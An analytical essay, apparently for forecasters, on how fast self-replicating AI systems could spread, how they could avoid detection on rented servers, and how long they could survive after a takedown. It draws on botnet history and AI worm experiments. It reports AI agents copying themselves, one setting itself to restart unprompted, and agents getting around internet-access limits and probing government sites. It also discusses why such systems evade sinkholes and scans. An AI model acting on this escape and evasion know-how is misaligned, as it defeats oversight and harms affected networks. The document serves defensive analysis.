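Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so it is reasonable to assume that each copy makes one attempt an hour. At the smaller Qwen model's 33 per cent success rate, the number of copies doubles in about 2.4 hours. At the larger model's 6 per cent on the third hop, it doubles in about 12 hours. The 33 per cent rests on 16 successes in 48 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 47 per cent, or a doubling time between 3.5 and 1.8 hours. Counting refusals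 as failures raises the smaller model's doubling time only to 2.9 hours. It raises the larger model's third-hop doubling time to about two days, because that model refused in 327 of 421 trials and succeeded in six.

The 81 per cent success rate for Opus 4.6 does not belong in this formula, because Opus did not copy itself. It installed a Qwen model, which would have gone on to copy itself at Qwen's success rate. An Opus agent that made one attempt an hour would add 0.81 Qwen copies an hour, or about 19 a day, and this steady growth would not compound. Palisade included Opus to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they catch up with it, and the number is useful for that purpose. If an open-weight model could install itself in 81 per cent of attempts, at one attempt an hour, its copies would double in about 70 minutes, close to Mirai's pace.

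All these doubling times assume that a suitable target is always available. In Palisade's experiments it was, because the researchers had put it there and named it in the prompt. On the open internet, a copy would need to find a machine it can reach, with a flaw it can exploit and the right hardware. In the tests, each of the smaller Qwen models ran on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest ran on two faster ones. Air and colleagues think the smaller models would also run on a high-end consumer graphics card, but accept that few internet-facing servers have a suitable GPU. They think finding those servers is probably the main bottleneck, though they didn't test this.

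Finding a target can easily take much longer than copying to it. If each copy needed two days to find a candidate and one hour for the attempt, the cycle would last 49 hours, and the doubling time at a 33 per cent success rate would be about five days instead of 2.4 hours. If real defences also cut the success rate to 3 per cent, the doubling time would be about seven weeks. The two-day search time is invented, but a success rate measured in a laboratory can't be converted into a speed without a measured search time. Palisade's paper also treats a laboratory result as a speed when it compares the 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. At 2.4 hours per doubling, ten days would allow about 100 doublings, but about 32 would put a copy on every IPv4 address. The limited supply of GPU servers would end exponential growth long before that.

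Bandwidth matters too, though somewhat differently than it did for Slammer. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as much as Slammer. Moving it within an hour takes a steady 260 megabits a second, which is ordinary between data centres, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about 13 hours. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would also attract attention. Air and colleagues reply in effect that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. Both are probably right, since a transfer that would look odd in an accounts department might look normal among the servers that have the necessary GPUs. In some trials the agents instead downloaded the weights from the public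 site Hugging Face, so the speed of the copy did not depend on the infected machine's connection.

### A worm that has to find its own way

The Toronto and Cambridge prototype that Clark described provides some evidence on how a worm spreads when nobody names its targets. It runs its model on the GPUs of infected computers, and it had to explore a network and work out an attack on each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household devices, each with at least one common flaw. After seven days, the worm had gained high-level access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations, and the average was about five.

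The outbreak grew from one machine to a little over 21 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours. The epidemic model gives a shorter doubling time, about 29 hours, because it accounts for the shrinking supply of clean machines. That is still around twelve times as long as the 2.4 hours from Palisade's figures, on a small network where every machine had some vulnerability. The two experiments used different models and harnesses, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much searching slows the spread. But the slower figure deserves more weight because it comes from an observed outbreak, while the faster one multiplies together steps from separate trials.

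The epidemic model doesn't fit this worm well because not every infected machine could run the AI. Machines without a suitable GPU could hold the harness and attack others, but they had to send their queries to an infected machine that had one. If most new victims were household devices, the number of infected machines might double several times while the number of running copies of the weights stayed the same, and the devices would eventually have to queue for answers. For such a worm, it makes sense to report a separate doubling time for each number.

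*N* could also change while the worm ran. The worm read public security notices and exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. A conventional worm's *N* falls as owners install patches, as Code Red's did between July and August, but the *N* of a worm like this one can rise whenever somebody publishes a new flaw. A doubling time measured in one week may therefore be a poor guide to the next week's, and the final size of the outbreak is even harder to predict.

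### Anthropic's TV boxes and their critics

Spreading to cheap devices would remove the shortage of GPU servers, but it would be much slower. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model on fifteen TV boxes, which shows that such hardware can hold a useful model. They did not let that model spread. They tested copying separately, by planting a worm on one of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai and the only open-weight model to complete every step, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

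Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices would have "a doubling time of days". This is a projection for a system that does not exist yet, and it depends on small models catching up with GLM-5.2. The researchers' rough estimate is that this will happen by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

Their results also suggest that the rate of spread might change over time. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. If each copy made one attempt per cycle and every other step succeeded, that would shorten the doubling time from 1.9 cycles to 1.1. Later copies of Code Red were no better at spreading than the first. Assuming a constant *β* based on early measurements of this kind of AI worm would underestimate its later growth,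 at least until it began to run out of devices.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, gave the most detailed criticism of the study. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines were "deliberately left unauthenticated", so the agents needed no password to get in. He argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what Anthropic's headline suggested. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo objected on similar grounds, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

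Much of this was already in Anthropic's post. Zhou and Freeman state that the devices had an open port that required no login, and that their result is therefore an upper bound on real-world success. They also state that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. As with Opus in the Palisade trials, a strong model placed copies of a weaker one, and nobody showed that the weaker one could keep spreading by itself. Kurtzer is right that this falls short of self-replication, and it is the study's most serious gap for estimating a doubling time.

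Of his other points, the open access bears directly on the speed, since a worm that had to break into each device would fail more often and take longer. The agents' instructions to spread have almost no bearing on it. Code Red's author also built it to spread, and that doesn't make the 23 minutes any less real. The instructions do matter to whether an AI would start copying itself unprompted, on which Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence. AISI's evaluations found no spontaneous attempts, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. But in a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. In any case, a person could give the instruction and then lose control of the result, as Morris did.

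### When the rate transfers

Doubling time is a good measure of an AI that can grow only by infecting more machines. Each new copy then adds a machine that somebody has to find and clean. The count should include only copies that can make further copies, or a strong model that installs weak ones will look like an epidemic. It should also cover several doublings, because an increase from three machines to six could be the start of exponential growth or the result of one agent succeeding three times by luck.

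Growth estimates also depend on how investigators find the copies. A network telescope receives the same share of a random scanner's probes every hour, so if its readings double, the worm has doubled in size. An AI that chooses its targets one at a time would send little or nothing to a telescope, and investigators would have to find the copies by following leads from one victim to the next. If they found 5 copies in one week, 10 in the next and 20 in the one after, the outbreak might be doubling weekly, or there might have been 40 copies all along and the investigators were getting better at finding them. The two cases call for very different responses, and investigators can tell them apart only by learning when each copy started running, which they may be able to recover from server logs.

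Doubling time is not useful for some uncontrolled systems, no matter how good the data are. A worm spreads at full speed because its author programmed it to, and it has no other way to grow. An agent pursuing a task may need only as much computing power as the task requires. If it runs on three servers in January and the same three in December, it has no doubling time, although it may have been uncontrolled all year. A forecasting question that required the number of copies to double within a month would resolve no. The growth rate also fails the distortion condition, because a system that can decide when to copy itself can control the measured rate, and slow growth may reflect a choice rather than a lack of ability.

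Fast growth can be just as misleading, because the growth rate is informative only for copies that nobody authorised. In OpenAI's July test, the number of instances grew from one to 1,200, which is more than ten doublings, and this might have happened in minutes. OpenAI's own systems started those instances, so starting them involved no loss of control. Any company that launches a popular AI product sees similar growth.

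Growth through purchases doesn't follow the epidemic curve either. 华尔街见闻 reports a calculation from the Anthropic study about Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 H100s, the data-centre GPUs that Palisade used for its largest model. Reaching that size from a single group would take 17 doublings, or about seven weeks if each took three days. According to Palisade, two H100s rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so an agent with money could rent 40 for $100 to $160 an hour and have the same output on the first day. Its growth would depend on its budget, so there would be no victims to count or *β* to estimate.

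The number of generations may be a better basis for a forecasting question than the speed of spread. Guan and colleagues recorded up to seven generations in their test network, and Palisade recorded three across its rented machines. A forecaster could ask whether an AI outside any test has produced five successive generations of working copies without a person's help. The question would eventually resolve yes even if the system deliberately took a month over each copy. It would still not count the agent on three servers, which has had no descendants and may never need any.

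## Sinkhole visibility and AI systems on rented servers

Researchers could measure how fast Code Red and Mirai grew because both sent traffic to machines the researchers controlled. Most botnet figures come from such machines, most commonly sinkholes. An AI running on three rented servers would send no traffic to these machines. Several companies would have records of it, in some ways better than those a botnet leaves, but someone would first need a reason to check them.

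### How a sinkhole works

The address from which a botnet's machines fetch their orders is usually a domain name like a website's, which the malware either contains or works out by a rule. An operator can point the name at a new server whenever somebody shuts down the old one, and defenders exploit the same feature:

1. Researchers obtain a copy of the malware and work out which names it calls.
2. They take control of a name. If nobody owns it, they can simply register it. If the operator owns it, they need a court order or the cooperation of the company that manages the registration.
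3. They change the name's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names, so that it points to their own server.
4. At its next call, each infected machine looks up the name, gets the new address and connects. The server accepts the connection, logs the time and the machine's IP address, and gives no orders.

Monrose describes an early study that sinkholed the chat servers of several botnets and found populations of up to 350,000. He notes that a sinkhole can measure only the footprint, because it can't show how many machines would have been connected to the real server at the same time. An operator who notices the change can also move the machines to another server, which distorts the count even though every machine is still infected.

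The security company FireEye set up a sinkhole after it shut down the Mega-D botnet in 2009. eWeek reported that 487,430 IP addresses from 214 countries connected in about five days, but that the busiest day had only 48,785 active bots. FireEye roughly estimated that 250,000 machines were infected by multiplying the number of addresses by 51 per cent, the share of connections that appeared to be unique, and warned that the method was crude. Torpig's ten-day ratio of almost seven addresses per machine would give only about 71,000 machines, although the ratio should be lower over five days.

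Sinkholes depend on three conditions, and Mega-D met all of them. First, its machines shared a meeting point, so FireEye could count them from one place. Second, the machines contacted it often. A machine that makes contact every 20 minutes, as Torpig's did, will appear in the log within the hour unless it is switched off. If it made contact only once a month, it would have about a one in six chance of appearing in a five-day log. Third, FireEye could take over the meeting point with help from internet providers, even though Mega-D's operators were known for moving their servers quickly.

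Because of this last condition, the best figures arrive late. CircleID's *Botnet Metrics and Calibration* compares sinkholes to rain gauges, which are accurate at one spot, and notes that sinkholes work only for a botnet that somebody has already defeated. FireEye's log of the machines that Mega-D left behind begins on the day of the takeover.

### Telescopes, crawlers and antivirus counts

Other instruments work without the operator's address. Help Net Security's *The difficulties in sizing up botnets* summarises the main ones, as described by Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks, a network security company. A network telescope can measure an outbreak while it is still growing, but it detects only machines that probe unused addresses. It misses malware that spreads by email or only inside one office network, and malware that has stopped scanning for new machines.

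Some botnets have no central server to take over. Their machines pass commands to one another, and each keeps a list of some of the others. Researchers can crawl such a botnet by requesting one machine's list, then the list of every machine on it, and so on until no new machines turn up. They must know the botnet's protocol to do this, and strong encryption can prevent it. A crawler also can't contact machines behind routers that block incoming connections, and these may be a large part of the botnet.

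Antivirus software detects infections on the computer itself, so its count doesn't depend on IP addresses. According to Nazario, only Microsoft could use this method effectively, because no other company's software was on enough computers around the world. Even Microsoft gets no data from computers without its software, and its tool can't count malware it can't yet detect.

All of these instruments except the telescope work only after someone has studied the malware. Researchers usually get their first copy from a victim's computer.

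### Three rented servers

Suppose an AI agent runs an open-weight model on three servers that it rents from a cloud company and pays for with money it has earned. It has no victims, so nobody complains of a slow computer or sends a suspicious file to a security company. It has no operator to contact for orders, so defenders have no address to take over. The three servers may exchange messages, but a defender would have to find one to learn where the others are. The agent also wouldn't show up on a network telescope.

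Traffic from an AI system on rented servers would be hard to pick out, because an agent that reads web pages, does paid work and calls online services looks much like the agents that the cloud company's other customers run. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mostly from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect that even agents attacking a company's network could blend in with the AI agents that the company uses for its own administration. An attacker must at some point do something harmful on the victim's network, which gives defenders a chance to notice it, but an agent that only rents servers may never give them that chance.

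An AI system running on a few rented servers is also harder to detect because it uses so few machines. If defenders have an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing each machine, they will almost certainly notice at least one in a botnet of 1,000. With three servers, the chance is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3 per cent. Botnet researchers can tolerate instruments that miss most infected machines because they still detect enough of them to know that the botnet exists.

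### Who could still see something

Several parties would nevertheless come into contact with such an agent.

| Who | What they hold | What they can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Account details, payments, chips rented, amount and destination of traffic | Whether a person directs the account |
| Payment firm | Payer, recipient, dates and amounts | What the servers do |
| Host of a model the agent calls | Prompts and the model's answers | What the agent does with other models |
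| Model download site | Accounts or addresses that fetched the weights | Where the copies went next |
| Researchers scanning for model servers | Servers that answer strangers | What is running on servers that don't answer |
| Operator of a decoy machine | Everything an intruder tries on the decoy | What agents do elsewhere |

A model's host can observe an agent most closely because it can read the agent's requests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations in which, by its estimate, agents built on its Claude Code tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect hosts to lose some of this advantage as attackers divide their work among several companies' models, so that each host sees only a fragment. An agent that runs its own open-weight model has no such host, although it might still send its hardest problems to a stronger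 hosted model. In one attack that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, DeepSeek's open model did the simple reconnaissance and Claude did the harder steps.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think cloud companies could help detect large-scale malicious AI use and unusual patterns of computing. But running a popular model around the clock on three servers is neither large-scale nor unusual. A download site has a similar problem, since one more download of a popular model looks like all the others.

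Internet scans provide the closest thing to a public count. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with the company Censys to find servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. In 293 days of scanning, the researchers found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. They saw 36 per cent of the hosts only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. They could not determine the network type for 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts, depending on the method.

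The scan counts servers that accept requests from the internet, and most of them presumably belong to people using them in the ordinary way. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so a host appears in the scan only if somebody has changed that setting. An AI that was not serving outside users would have no reason to change it, so its servers could run the same models as the 175,108 hosts without appearing in the count.

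Decoy machines, or honeypots, have no legitimate users, so almost any contact with one is suspicious. Palisade Research built one that could distinguish AI agents from simpler programs and people, partly by how quickly they replied. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible agents, three of which passed both of its tests. One simple program can account for thousands of attempts, so these figures don't show what share of attackers are AI agents. The decoy also covered only a small part of the internet and looked like a low-value target.

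Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near things that a self-sustaining AI would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. This could give early warning of an AI that steals, but one that buys what it needs may never touch a decoy. The researchers also say that telling whether a caught autonomous agent is still under human control is an unsolved problem.

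Some of the best evidence so far has come from services that nobody set up to detect agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of a service that scans web pages on request. About 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 may have come from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The researchers, from the nonprofit Transluce and several other organisations, linked at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive, which agents had also used to fetch pages. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining information that was not already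 public.

### Why there is no public count

FireEye could publish its Mega-D figures within days because it owned the log, none of its customers were in it, and a large number was good publicity for a security company. But a cloud company's records concern paying customers who expect confidentiality, and publishing a count of uncontrolled agents would mean admitting that its own service had hosted them. The company would also have to establish that no person was directing an account before counting it, which it can't do from billing records.

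Payment firms and model hosts have similar reasons to keep quiet. Some model developers publish reports on misuse, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues say these reports are often selective and slow. OpenAI's come out every few months. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign appeared long after the attacks and did not explain how it had measured the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that policymakers have almost no empirical basis for judging how common autonomous attacks are.

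Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange where model developers and cloud companies would pool their warning signs. It would be modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, which does this for online fraud and has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. An exchange could help with an agent that uses a little of several companies' services and looks harmless to each of them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that it would be less useful for an open-weight model that somebody runs independently.

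For now, outsiders keep the closest thing to a public record. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists notable agent activity on the open internet, including reports by volunteers. An entry from October 2026 on searches of historical newspapers reads "Model and operator unknown". The list is useful evidence that particular events happened, but its length depends on how many people are looking and where.

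### The hijacking agent of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an AI agent that searched the internet for unprotected language models and used them to plan attacks. They had studied it with a decoy that posed as an open AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy captured the agent's full instructions that summer. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including finding targets, stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The request came with about 74 tools. A day later, a second request arrived from a different address with a hidden script for installing mining software, apparently on camera servers.

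Symantec captured a plan, but it is unclear how much of it the agent had carried out elsewhere. The decoy ran none of the tools, so its log can't show how many machines the agent infected, how much it earned, or whether it ever got close to 100,000 actions. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but this is not a count of agents. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of the requests came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions on other decoys in December 2025 and January 2026, which is also not a count of agents.

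People ran the agent. Symantec refers to its operators, who sent their whole working prompt to the decoy because they believed a real model would carry it out. The prompt included a "Skynet" mode in which the model was to use its tools without asking permission. The operators therefore did not make the individual decisions, but they had chosen the goal and supplied the tools, and presumably they kept the cryptocurrency. The hijacked model did only the planning, while the operators' own software did the scanning and mining. They could probably have stopped the agent by switching that software off.

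Other decoys caught similar operations in 2026. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations* describes three operators who used Zenity's exposed model servers between March and May, and Sysdig observed an attacker doing much the same in June. The researchers attributed all these cases to human operators.

News coverage could still mislead a forecaster. TechRadar covered the Symantec case under the headline *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026). A forecasting question that required only a major outlet's report of a rogue AI agent could have resolved yes on that headline.

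The operators reached Symantec's decoy because they wanted free computing power. If they had rented a server, the decoy might never have received their prompt.

### Whether low visibility means absence

Nobody has publicly identified an AI that runs beyond everyone's control, and there are good reasons to think this is because none exists. The 30,000 urlquery scans suggest that agents have not been especially discreet so far. A system on rented servers should in one respect be easier to find than a botnet, because renting a server creates billing and identity records and infecting someone's TV box doesn't. The company that rents out the server can also switch it off. Bills have exposed stolen computing power before. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that hijacked model access has left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands.

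But those victims had a reason to complain, because they received bills for something they had not used. An agent that pays for its own servers is both the user and the payer, so nobody receives an unexpected bill. The identity records may also name the wrong person if the account is stolen or somebody opened it on the agent's behalf. The strictness of the identity checks matters a great deal, but even an accurate name doesn't show whether that person is still in charge.

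The urlquery records also show how long agent activity can go unreported. Cable and colleagues published on 23 September and dated some of the activity to 6 March 2026 at the latest, at least two months before any incident then publicly known. The agents had tried to hack an Australian government website on 20 and 21 June. A question asking whether any AI agent had attacked a government website by 30 June would probably have resolved no if settled that day, because the attempt was not yet public, whether or not OpenAI knew about it. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, described these attacks as undisclosed and reported that the agents might still have been active in the weeks before the article was published.

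How much a lack of sightings should reassure anyone depends on how likely the instruments were to detect the system. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that an uncontrolled system exists, and *d* the probability that somebody would have detected and reported it if it did. If there are no reports, the probability that it exists falls to

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

If the prior probability *p* that a system exists is 10 per cent, a lack of sightings lowers it to about 1 per cent when the chance of detecting such a system, *d*, is 90 per cent, but only to about 9 per cent when *d* is 10 per cent. For a worm that scans at random, *d* is close to 100 per cent. For an agent on a hosted model, it depends on how closely the host checks its customers and whether it reports what it finds. For an open-weight model on three rented servers with its bills paid, a *d* of more than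 a few per cent is hard to justify in the first months. The lack of sightings is therefore good evidence against a large AI worm but very weak evidence against a small system on rented servers.

The billing records would be much more useful once somebody had a lead, because the cloud company could look up when an account opened, which servers it had rented and for how long, and whether other accounts used the same payment method. FireEye's log, by contrast, could not show when each Mega-D machine was infected, and it missed machines that their owners had cleaned before the takeover.

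## Persistence after takedown and systems that change themselves

Finding an uncontrolled system helps only if somebody can then shut it down for good. One measure of how well a botnet persists is its survival after takedown, which is its live population some time later divided by its live population on the day of the takedown. A botnet that falls from 100,000 machines to 60,000 in a year has a one-year survival of 60 per cent. A botnet can persist because infected machines keep running without orders, because an operator builds a new botnet, or because the software re-establishes itself without anyone's help. Malware provides clear examples of the first two, but only a partial precedent for the third, which is the main worry about AI.

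### Conficker's leftover machines

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Every day, infected machines tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names, and the operators needed to register only one of them to send new commands. From early 2009, an industry group registered or blocked the names in advance and pointed them at sinkholes. The group made two mistakes that March, which let the operators reach and upgrade part of the botnet, but the operators later abandoned the botnet.

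*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to track the number of infected machines. In most countries, the number kept rising until about the end of 2010, because infected machines went on infecting others without any orders, so survival after takedown was above 100 per cent for nearly two years. The number then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The median rate across 62 countries was 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year, and the range was from about 23 to more than 50 per cent a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

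National centres in several countries told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers remove the malware, but Conficker infections there fell no faster than elsewhere. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator. That was probably a mistake, since about 15 per cent of the addresses in the sinkhole of a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's. Comparing the logs day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, gave 6 per cent. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the owners who had still not cleaned their machines "might remain infected forever".

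### Emotet's return

Emotet, a botnet that spread through spam and then installed other malware, shows the opposite pattern. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, police took over its servers in January 2021 and removed the malware from infected computers on 25 April. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, recalls a few leftover emails in the weeks after the takedown and then nothing new until November, so survival by the usual measure was close to zero.

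On the evening of 14 November, machines in a different botnet, Trickbot, started downloading a new version of Emotet. Somebody had compiled it about 35 minutes earlier, according to a timestamp in *tl;dr* (2021), the security blog cyber.wtf's first report of the return. New Emotet spam was circulating by the next day.

No count of infected machines could have predicted this, because the source code survived, along with someone's access to another botnet. An AI system could return in the same way if its developer, or a thief, kept the weights and the harness. Anyone writing a forecasting question about whether a system "came back" after a shutdown therefore has to specify whether a restart by a person counts.

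### Systems that re-establish themselves

The closest precedent in malware is Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023, an update replaced the malware on these devices with a harmless program. It is unclear whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent the update. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in 2022.

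Mozi's infections were mostly brief, unlike those on Conficker's leftover machines. Half lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was 49 hours. If that average holds for the whole botnet, Mozi needs about 6,000 new infections a day to stay the same size. It gets them because every infected device keeps a copy of the malware and passes it on, so defenders have no central server to seize. A few stable devices also keep the network connected. Only 83 devices were active throughout the measurements, but 71 per cent of the others had at least one of those 83 in their contact lists.

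Mozi is only a partial precedent for uncontrolled AI systems because it cannot change. Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions or commands, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. It will presumably die out when people stop connecting devices with the flaws it exploits. Its operators may also not have lost control permanently. Many of the infected machines still try to report to an address that is offline but registered, so whoever controls that address might be able to revive the botnet.

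In one laboratory run of the AI worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026, the researchers mistakenly packaged administrator passwords for the test network with the worm. The agents found the passwords and spread quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers shut the agents down by hand but missed one, and the worm spread through the network again. The passwords made this regrowth far easier than it would normally be, and the researchers left the run out of their main results. In two other runs, an agent set up an infected machine so that the agent would restart if somebody killed it, although nobody had told it to do this.

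### A race between copying and removal

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of persistence as a race. The paper, which is about AI agents that pay for their own operation, describes four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks, with a person supplying accounts and servers | Ending the process or withdrawing its passwords |
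| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Shutting down the one server or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start new copies on other servers and pass on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than they appear |
| 4 | Change its own strategy, tools and code when conditions change | No single organisation can stop it |

An agent reaches Level 3 when it can survive the loss of any one server. Qu and colleagues give the condition for this as

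spawn rate > takedown rate

Both rates have to be per copy to be comparable. Let *b* be the number of new copies each running copy starts per day, and *d* the daily rate at which defenders remove each copy, so a copy lasts 1/*d* days on average. Starting from *n* copies, the expected number after *t* days is *n* × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*), which grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if it is smaller.

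Guan and colleagues' worm doubled about every 38 hours with nobody removing it, so each copy produced another about every 55 hours (38 / 0.69). To shrink an outbreak like that, defenders would have to remove copies after less than 55 hours on average. If they took 110 hours, they would remove copies at half the rate the worm made them, and the outbreak would be expected to grow.

Even then, it might die out by chance. Let *q* be the probability that a lineage starting from one copy eventually disappears. Either defenders remove that copy before it has copied itself, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it makes a copy first, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). In the second case there are two copies, and both of their lineages have to die out, which has probability *q*^2 if they are independent. So

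*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *b*/(*b* + *d*) × *q*^2

Multiplying by *b* + *d* and rearranging gives

(*q* − 1)(*bq* − *d*) = 0

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. The smaller one is correct because the probability that the lineage has already died out starts at zero, rises over time, and can't pass the first solution it reaches. If removal is at least as fast as copying, extinction is certain. If removal runs at half the copying rate, one copy's lineage dies out with probability 1/2. The lineages of ten independent copies all die out with probability (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000.

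| Removal rate compared with copying rate | 1 copy at the start | 3 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 25% | 1.6% | about 1 in a million |
| One half | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Nine tenths | 90% | 73% | 35% |

A new lineage can die out even when its spawn rate is above its takedown rate, which Qu and colleagues give as the condition for persistence. A lineage that starts from a single copy and comfortably meets this condition can still have an even chance of dying out. In that case, about a third of such first copies would disappear before copying themselves once. Defenders therefore gain much more from removing the first few copies than from removing the same number later.

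### When one company can stop every copy

The figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes that what happens to one copy has no effect on the others. Suppose instead that all ten copies run at one cloud company, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that the company links the accounts and closes them all on the same day, before any copy has moved elsewhere. The chance of extinction is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.201

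This chance is about 200 times as high as before, and it would still be 20 per cent with a hundred copies. If the copies were spread over three companies, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of closing its accounts, the chance of all three doing so would be only 0.8 per cent. The number of companies that would have to act separately is therefore a better guide to survival than the number of copies. Sharing warnings between companies helps defenders because one company's discovery then makes the others more likely to act.

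Copies can also depend on the same money. Qu and colleagues consider an arrangement in which all the copies use a single cryptocurrency wallet that the developer can empty. Emptying it would stop every copy, no matter how many cloud companies they had spread to.

Guan and colleagues designed their worm to have no such weak point. If an infected machine running the model goes offline, the agents that relied on it send their queries to another. But in the seven-day runs, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs so that they could test several networks at once. Switching off that pool would have stopped every agent, so these runs don't show that the worm could have survived the loss of the machines running its model. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may also have made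 the worm spread faster, so the 55 hours may be too short.

### Unpaid servers and stored weights

Conficker's machines stayed infected because their owners neglected them. An AI system on rented servers, however, has to keep paying for them, because a cloud company switches off a server when the bill goes unpaid. If defenders freeze the system's money, all its copies may stop within one billing period, even if nobody knows where they are. Freezing money would not stop an AI on hacked machines in this way.

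A stored copy of the weights, however, can outlast every running copy. Running the largest Qwen model from the Palisade experiments on two H100 GPUs would cost about $3,600 to $5,800 a month at the prices Palisade gives. Storing its 119 gigabytes would cost less than $3 a month, assuming two cents per gigabyte. A copy on a hacked machine or a disk in somebody's drawer costs the system nothing and can stay there indefinitely. A system built on an open-weight model doesn't need to store the weights, because they are on public download sites. It would need to preserve only its harness, notes and keys, which are much smaller.

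Under the extinction formula, an outbreak ends when no copies are running, but it may not be over if stored copies remain. A stored copy does nothing until something starts it. If another agent or an automatic job starts it, the system has re-established itself, whereas a restart by a person is closer to the Emotet case. After a shutdown, investigators should therefore report running and stored copies separately and say what could still start the stored ones.

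### Recognising malware that has changed

Anyone who claims that a system survived must also show that the survivor is the same system. Malware researchers mostly group infections into families by their code and the servers they contact. Researchers at cyber.wtf used both code and traffic to identify the new Emotet. It sent its data in the same unusual way and its code was scrambled in a similar style, though its encryption was different. They correctly concluded that it "smells like Emotet, looks like Emotet, behaves like Emotet". Such resemblance can show that two programs share code, but not that the same people were running them.

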